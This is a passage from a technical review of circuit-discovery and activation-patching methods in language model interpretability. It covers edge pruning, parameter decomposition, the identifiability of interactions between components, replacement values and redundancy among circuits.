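Another approach is to let an optimiser search over subsets. Subnetwork probing, an early version, learns a mask for each part of the network that determines whether to keep it. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, apply the idea to edges. Each edge has a mask z between 0 and 1, and the component at the receiving end gets

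z × (clean output) + (1 − z) × (corrupted output)

The optimiser adjusts all the masks together to keep the model's predictions the same while removing as many edges as possible. It then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Each mask's gradient depends on the current values of the others, so the search can respond to interactions that a single score for each edge would miss.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared this with ACDC and with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients in the full model to score every edge. All three methods removed about 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges on a version of the IOI task with 30 sentence templates. The table shows the time each method took on one H100 graphics processor and the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the model's (0 means identical).

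| Method | 200 examples: divergence; time | 100,000 examples: divergence; time |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92; 5.2 hours | Too slow to run |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47; 21 seconds | 3.78; 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25; 46 minutes | 0.20; 51 minutes |

For comparison, choosing randomly between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69. The differences were smaller on a single-template version of IOI and on a pronoun task. Interactions may explain part of the gap on the harder version, but the comparison doesn't separate their effect from other sources of error. Edge attribution patching also makes errors on single edges, and the order in which ACDC removes edges can lead it to wrong results.

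The largest test used CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.88 million edges, on the task of deciding whether a logical expression is true. It took 32 H100s, partly because the method has to store every component's output separately instead of adding them into the residual stream. When the prompt contained only instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges got 79.3% of the answers right, compared with 82.0% for the full model. With worked examples in the prompt, a circuit of 1,464 edges got 87.3% right, compared with 89.3% for the full model.

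This shows that a search over joint removals is possible in a model of 13 billion parameters, but the search yields only one circuit and doesn't measure how strongly its parts interact. The objective favours removing edges, so the search may also discard redundant ones, as Chen and colleagues found with other methods. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

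### Using fewer, larger components

Grouping components reduces the number of experiments needed to measure interactions. The seven roles in the IOI circuit, treated as seven components, have 21 pairs and 128 subsets, few enough to test them all. The 12 layers of GPT-2 small have 66 pairs and 4,096 subsets.

Grouping heads hides interactions within each group and opposing effects that cancel. Sorting heads by role avoids some of this but requires knowing the roles first. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest automating that step. Sorting by layer doesn't require knowing the roles, but a layer can mix heads with unrelated functions.

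Kramár and colleagues instead patch arbitrary blocks of components, then test the members of the blocks with the largest effects. This takes fewer runs to find important components, but it assumes that effects roughly add up, so a block containing two members with strong, opposing effects can look unimportant.

Gradient-based estimates also work poorly for grouped components. Nanda found attribution patching reasonably accurate for head outputs but poor for the whole residual stream, because a linear approximation gets worse as the change gets larger. Researchers who group components to save runs may therefore have to run activation patching on the groups rather than estimate its effects with gradients.

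### Training parts to be removable in any combination

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to split a model's weights into parts that can be removed without disturbing one another, rather than accepting heads and neurons as the components. Two methods from 2025, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, were tested mainly on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a small but full language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

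The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. A second network estimates how much each subcomponent matters at each token. During training, the method removes random combinations of the unimportant subcomponents, wholly or partly, and penalises any change in the model's predictions. It also searches for the combinations whose removal changes the predictions most, and penalises those changes too.

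Requiring that the model still work after removing any combination of the unimportant parts is stricter than requiring that it still work after removing all of them together. If two parts cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does, so both have to count as important. Two parts that back each other up also can't both count as unimportant, because removing both does damage.

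The finished decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. The table shows the model's prediction error on new text (lower is better), leaving out the remainder.

| Subcomponents kept | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All | 2.72 |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 |
| Only those with an importance above zero | 2.94 |
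| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

These increases are larger than they look, because the original model had already reached an error of 2.94 after 12% of its training and 2.84 after 27%.

Deliberately chosen combinations do much more damage. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320, compared with about 67 when every weight matrix is set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete resistance to such a search wouldn't necessarily be desirable. Still, the supposedly unimportant parts can have very large joint effects that random combinations rarely reveal, so any method that tests additivity on random subsets could miss them.

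The decomposition doesn't measure interactions among the subcomponents that matter. At a typical token, 205 subcomponents matter, which makes 20,910 pairs, and the method places no limit on how strongly these subcomponents interact.

### The largest models tested

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct appears to be the largest language model in which interactions between particular components have been tested by ablation. Butler and colleagues covered 288 of its 1,024 heads in the pruning experiment described earlier, which took 1.8 million question runs in total. Each of their three groups of 96 heads has only 4,560 pairs, so testing every pair directly would have taken about as much computation as their 5,000 random subsets. Sparse recovery was still worthwhile because it can also detect interactions among three or more heads and covers contexts in which other heads are missing. With all 1,024 heads in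 one group, sparse recovery would save much more computation on pairs, if its assumptions still held.

The simpler comparison between one component and the rest of the model needs far fewer runs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues extended it to larger GPT-2 models and to the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The rank correlation between noising and denoising scores fell as low as 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL, compared with about 0.51 for both tasks in GPT-2 small. Interactions may therefore matter more in larger models, although two tasks are too few to establish a trend.

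Researchers have ablated groups of heads in still larger models without calculating interactions. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) reports results for Llama3-70B on tasks that the model learns from examples in the prompt. Average accuracy was 81.1% in the intact model, 77.9% with random heads ablated, 26.9% with previous token heads ablated and 0.9% with induction heads ablated.

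Calculating the interaction between the two groups would take only one more measurement, with both ablated, but accuracy would be a poor outcome measure. Ablating the groups separately lowers accuracy by 54.2 and 80.2 percentage points, and ablating both can't lower it by more than 81.1. The interaction would therefore be −53.3 points or lower, even if the two groups contributed independently to the logits.

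## Can patching data settle how components interact?

More data reduces sampling error, but it can't distinguish between two accounts of a mechanism that predict the same result in every experiment the researcher runs. Statisticians call a question identifiable if enough data of a given kind would leave only one answer. The effect of removing a known set of components is identifiable, because the researcher can ablate the set and measure the change, but the effect's implications for the mechanism may not be. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this distinction for mediation analysis, where the data determine the size of a component's effect but not whether the mechanism is located in that component, since other components may be able to perform the same function.

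### What single patches leave undetermined

In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan work out which interactions single patches can't detect. Suppose component A feeds component B, and each component's output is summarised by one number, a for A and b for B. Every run of the model is then a point (a, b) in a plane, and an account of the mechanism is a formula for the outcome y at each point.

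Patching B leaves A at its clean value a₀, so all of these runs lie on the line a = a₀. Patching A lets B recompute. If B's response is affine, these runs all lie on a second line, b = ma + c. Single patches never leave the two lines, whichever prompts supply the replacement values. The term

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero on both lines, so adding any multiple of it to y changes no single-patch result.

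For example, let a₀ = 0 and b = a/2, and compare two accounts:

y = a + b

y = a + b + a(b − a/2)

Patching A to 2 moves B to 1, and both accounts give 3. Patching B to 3 leaves A at 0, and both again give 3. But if the researcher patches A to 2 and B to 3 together, the first account gives 5 and the second gives 9.

The researcher could instead patch A while holding B at its clean value b₀. This would also separate the two accounts, but it would miss the product (a − a₀)(b − b₀). Kadu and colleagues prove that when m isn't zero, each method detects a difference that the other misses. Together, the methods miss only terms of degree three or higher.

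They also calculate how much remains undetermined if y can be any polynomial of degree three or less. Along a straight line, a cubic has four coefficients, so the first component's line supplies four constraints. The lines for different components all meet at the clean state, so each further line supplies only three new constraints.

| Components | Coefficients in a general cubic | Constraints from single patches | Share undetermined |
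|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 71.4% |

These are shares of the possible formulas, not chances of being wrong, because a real network might contain none of the undetected terms. Patching all the components together, using every combination of four values for each, would determine every coefficient. That takes 16 runs for two components and 1,024 for five.

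Single patches miss fewer interactions when the connection is curved. If B's response passes through a normalisation step, the second line becomes a curve, and the lowest-degree nonzero polynomial that is zero along it has degree four. Multiplying by (a − a₀) to cover the first line gives degree five, so single patches can detect every cubic interaction. With a softmax, only the zero polynomial is zero along the whole curve, so single patches can detect polynomial interactions of any degree. These results assume a continuous range of replacement values. With finitely many runs, some nonzero polynomial of high enough degree is always zero at every tested point, so the patches cannot detect it.

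Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs of trained models (GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B), each with a pair of attention-layer outputs. The recomputed values scattered around the fitted line instead of falling exactly on it, so single patches always gave some evidence about a cubic term, though it was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the mean square of the term above was more than ten times larger under joint patching than under single patching. Other things being equal, a researcher would need very roughly ten times as many single patches as joint patches to estimate that term equally precisely.

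Weak evidence can lead to very bad estimates. On the IOI heads, Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic to single patches and used it to predict the transport contrast, the change in one head's effect after an upstream head changes. The typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting no change. The 185-run analysis is exploratory because they chose it after inspecting the data. It concerns how visible an interaction would be and doesn't show that the models contain one.

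### The replacement value defines the interaction

Joint patching fills in the missing points of the plane, but the researcher still has to choose which points to compare. Suppose y = ab, and ablation replaces a with a′ and b with b′. The interaction of the removal effects is then

I(A, B) = −(a − a′)(b − b′)

If a and b are both 1 on the clean prompt, replacing them with zero gives an interaction of −1. Replacing them with an average of 0.5 gives −0.25, and replacing them with values from another prompt, such as a′ = 0 and b′ = 2, gives +1. The mechanism is the same and the measurements are exact in all three cases, so more data wouldn't show that one of these values is the true interaction.

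In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show how much this choice can matter. They studied Pythia models on a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some other words, then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". They kept a core set of connections, ablated the rest, and measured how much accuracy rose when they also kept some extra connections. In Pythia-410M, accuracy rose by 45 percentage points when the ablated connections carried values from another prompt, by 36 points when they carried averages, and by 0.1 points when they carried zeros. Zero ablation had damaged the model so badly that the extra connections could hardly help.

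The range of replacement values matters too. When Kadu and colleagues compared single with joint patching, 105 of 185 runs seemed to contain a term that joint patching measured less well than single patching did. But the single patches included values more extreme than any from a real prompt, and the joint patches did not. After they matched the ranges, only 9 runs seemed to contain such a term.

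### States the model never reaches by itself

Patching in values from real prompts can still create an unrealistic state, because those values may never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. A researcher takes the first neuron's value from a point on the right edge and the second's from a point on the top edge. The combined state is √2 × r from the centre, about 41% further out than any natural state can be. They prove that patching eventually produces a state outside the natural region for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the neuron axes.

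Grant and colleagues also found that three common intervention methods produced unnatural activations in real models. Jointly ablating heads, which was not one of the three methods, also combines values that may never occur together.

An unnatural state is harmless if the later layers ignore whatever is unusual about it. It is misleading if it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural inputs of that kind never use. In their example, one neuron computes

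max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The neuron is inactive on all four. The researchers then shift the class B activations by the average difference between the classes. The network now answers A, as intended, but on one of the two inputs its whole score comes from this neuron. The experiment appears to confirm a hypothesis about how the network recognises A, even though the network never uses this neuron without the shift.

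An ordinary patch can activate the same neuron. Copying h₂ from the second class A input into the first gives (1, 1, 1, 0), and the neuron's output rises from 0 to 1. A researcher would conclude that h₁ and h₂ interact strongly, although no natural input activates both.

This can happen even when the patched network gives the intended answer. In an extended version of the example, the patched network gives that answer until an unrelated activation exceeds 0.75, then switches to a third class. Without the patch, that activation would have to reach 1 to cause the switch. Grant and colleagues reduced the shift in a 7-billion-parameter model, with no loss of accuracy, by penalising interventions that moved activations away from natural ones. However, a smaller shift can still activate a hidden pathway, and they have no general test for whether a shift is harmful. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*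 (2026) explains that such a test is hard to build because nobody knows in advance which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

This problem affects some claims about interactions more than others. How the heads outside the IOI circuit behave once the circuit is ablated, for example, may reveal little about what they do in the intact model. But a claim about backups is about how the model responds to damage, so testing it requires putting the model into a state it doesn't normally reach. The backup may respond only to one artificial kind of damage and not to the loss of the primary heads in general. Repeating the test with several replacement values, as Gong and colleagues did for the name movers, reduces that risk.

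### The choice of components can create or remove an interaction

Suppose the outcome is the product of two activations, y = uv. A researcher who patches u and v separately will find an interaction. But the same function is

uv = ¼(u + v)² − ¼(u − v)²

so a researcher who patches the sum s = u + v and the difference d = u − v will find none, because s and d contribute separate terms. Both descriptions of the network are correct. Neurons and heads are convenient units, but researchers also patch directions that combine many neurons, and the activations don't determine which set of units is the right one.

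Merging components hides the interactions between them, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that coarser descriptions could absorb redundancy this way. But merging doesn't remove a group's interactions with the rest of the model, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that changing the unit of analysis has its own predictable failure modes. A simplified description can also discard an interaction by accident. Kadu and colleagues note this risk in their own analysis of the 185 runs, which reduced each attention output to a single number.

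The results of the copying experiments differed greatly depending on whether Makou and colleagues kept individual connections or whole components. In one test, they kept only the core, meaning the connections common to all their circuits. In the other, they kept every outgoing connection of any component with at least one core connection. Accuracy in Pythia-1.4B was 85 percentage points higher in the second test. The core seemed almost complete when they treated components as wholes, but it depended heavily on connections outside it.

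### How many explanations fit one small network?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests would single out one explanation if a researcher could check every candidate. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR. They then tested each possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the test inputs.

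Next they tried to describe each circuit as a set of logic gates. A description counted as valid if every neuron's activations matched the output of its gate. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid descriptions, for a total of 45,543.

They also tried the reverse, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. To count as a match, the neurons had to respond to interventions exactly as the algorithm's variables would. They found perfect matches for two different XOR algorithms, in 159 different placements, so this strict causal test didn't determine which algorithm the network used or where.

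The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, and no network had only one. The number fell when the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so the toy results don't show how many explanations to expect in them. The raw counts also exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because a working circuit often still works with a useless connection added, and the two versions count separately.

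### Treating explanations as estimates

Méloux and a partly different group of co-authors respond to these results in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They propose that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

Under this proposal, researchers would state which interventions the explanation should predict, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They would report how uncertain the result is and whether the same method finds an explanation in a network with random weights. If several explanations fit equally well, they would report all of them. The comparison with random networks can change a conclusion. Simple classifiers trained on the layers of the language model BERT judged the sentiment of film reviews much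 better than chance, but not significantly better than classifiers trained on randomly initialised copies of BERT.

Different interventions can sometimes make an unidentifiable question identifiable, but better statistics can't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with an OR gate. Components A and B both copy the input X, and the output is 1 if either is 1. A alone, B alone, and both together each reproduce the output perfectly when everything else is set to 0. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and no preference that treats them equally can break the tie, because they are interchangeable.

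If we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit that contains only B predicts 0, so the experiment rules it out. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit that contains only A, which leaves only the circuit that contains both A and B.

This works because the experiment adds an intervention for which the candidate explanations predict different results. Adding interventions can never enlarge the set of explanations that fit perfectly, but which interventions a researcher needs depends on the kind of redundancy. In the earlier example where any two of three components are enough, the researcher would have to set two components at once. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which combinations of components will distinguish the candidates.

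### Is the model redundant, or is the method unreliable?

If a model has two routes to the same answer, a method can find a different faithful circuit on each of two runs and be correct both times, but it would be wrong to call either circuit the only mechanism. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that if two sets of connections with little overlap contribute nearly the same amounts to the logits, and the difference is too small to change any answer, both sets preserve the model's accuracy. The theorem assumes this redundancy, along with approximately linear effects, so it shows what redundancy would cause without showing that a particular model has it.

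Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for the copying task from five trained Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used groups of tokens that were rare or common in the training data, with three independent samples for each condition. In the largest model, two circuits for the same group shared only 38.5% of their combined connections on average. Yet a circuit found with one sample worked about as well on another, with 99.0% to 101.7% of the original accuracy. Connections found for only one group of tokens improved accuracy on the other groups by 81% to 97% as much as on their own group.

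This doesn't seem to be because the method can't detect different mechanisms. The researchers trained small transformers to follow either of two rules, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for the two rules. In these models, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

However, the circuits for the copying task can't fully replace each other. Removing all of a circuit's connections reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to less than half a percent in the other six, even though the connections found only in other circuits remained. In the four larger models, the connections common to at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Any redundancy is probably in the parts where the circuits differ.

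Makou and colleagues list three possible reasons for those differences: noise in the search, several equally small circuits that pass the same test, and real redundancy in the model. They conclude that only targeted ablation of multiple circuits could establish real redundancy. In one such experiment, a researcher would take two faithful circuits and identify the connections unique to each. The researcher would then ablate each set separately, and both together, leaving the rest of the model intact.

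| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Neither set matters alone, but losing both does damage | The two sets back each other up |
| Losing both does little | The differences are by-products of the search, or another route remains |
| Losing one set alone does damage | The intact model relies on that set, although a circuit without it passes the faithfulness test |
| The two sets matter on different prompts | The task combines two mechanisms |

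*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can use different mechanisms for different examples of what researchers regard as a single task, and that a search over the whole task merges these mechanisms into one circuit. Averaging over prompts could therefore make specialised routes look redundant.

The experiment would also need a continuous outcome such as the logit difference. Ablating random sets of connections of the same size would show how much damage to expect from any ablation that large. If ablating both circuits' sets did little damage, the researcher would have to repeat the test with more circuits before ruling out a third route. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* avoids this problem within small groups of neurons by testing every subset, which shows directly whether non-overlapping parts of a group can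 each perform the task. Whole circuits have too many connections to test every subset, but comparing two circuits takes only four runs per prompt. Extracting the circuits takes much more compute, about 736 GPU-hours for the copying study, but Makou and colleagues have already done it.
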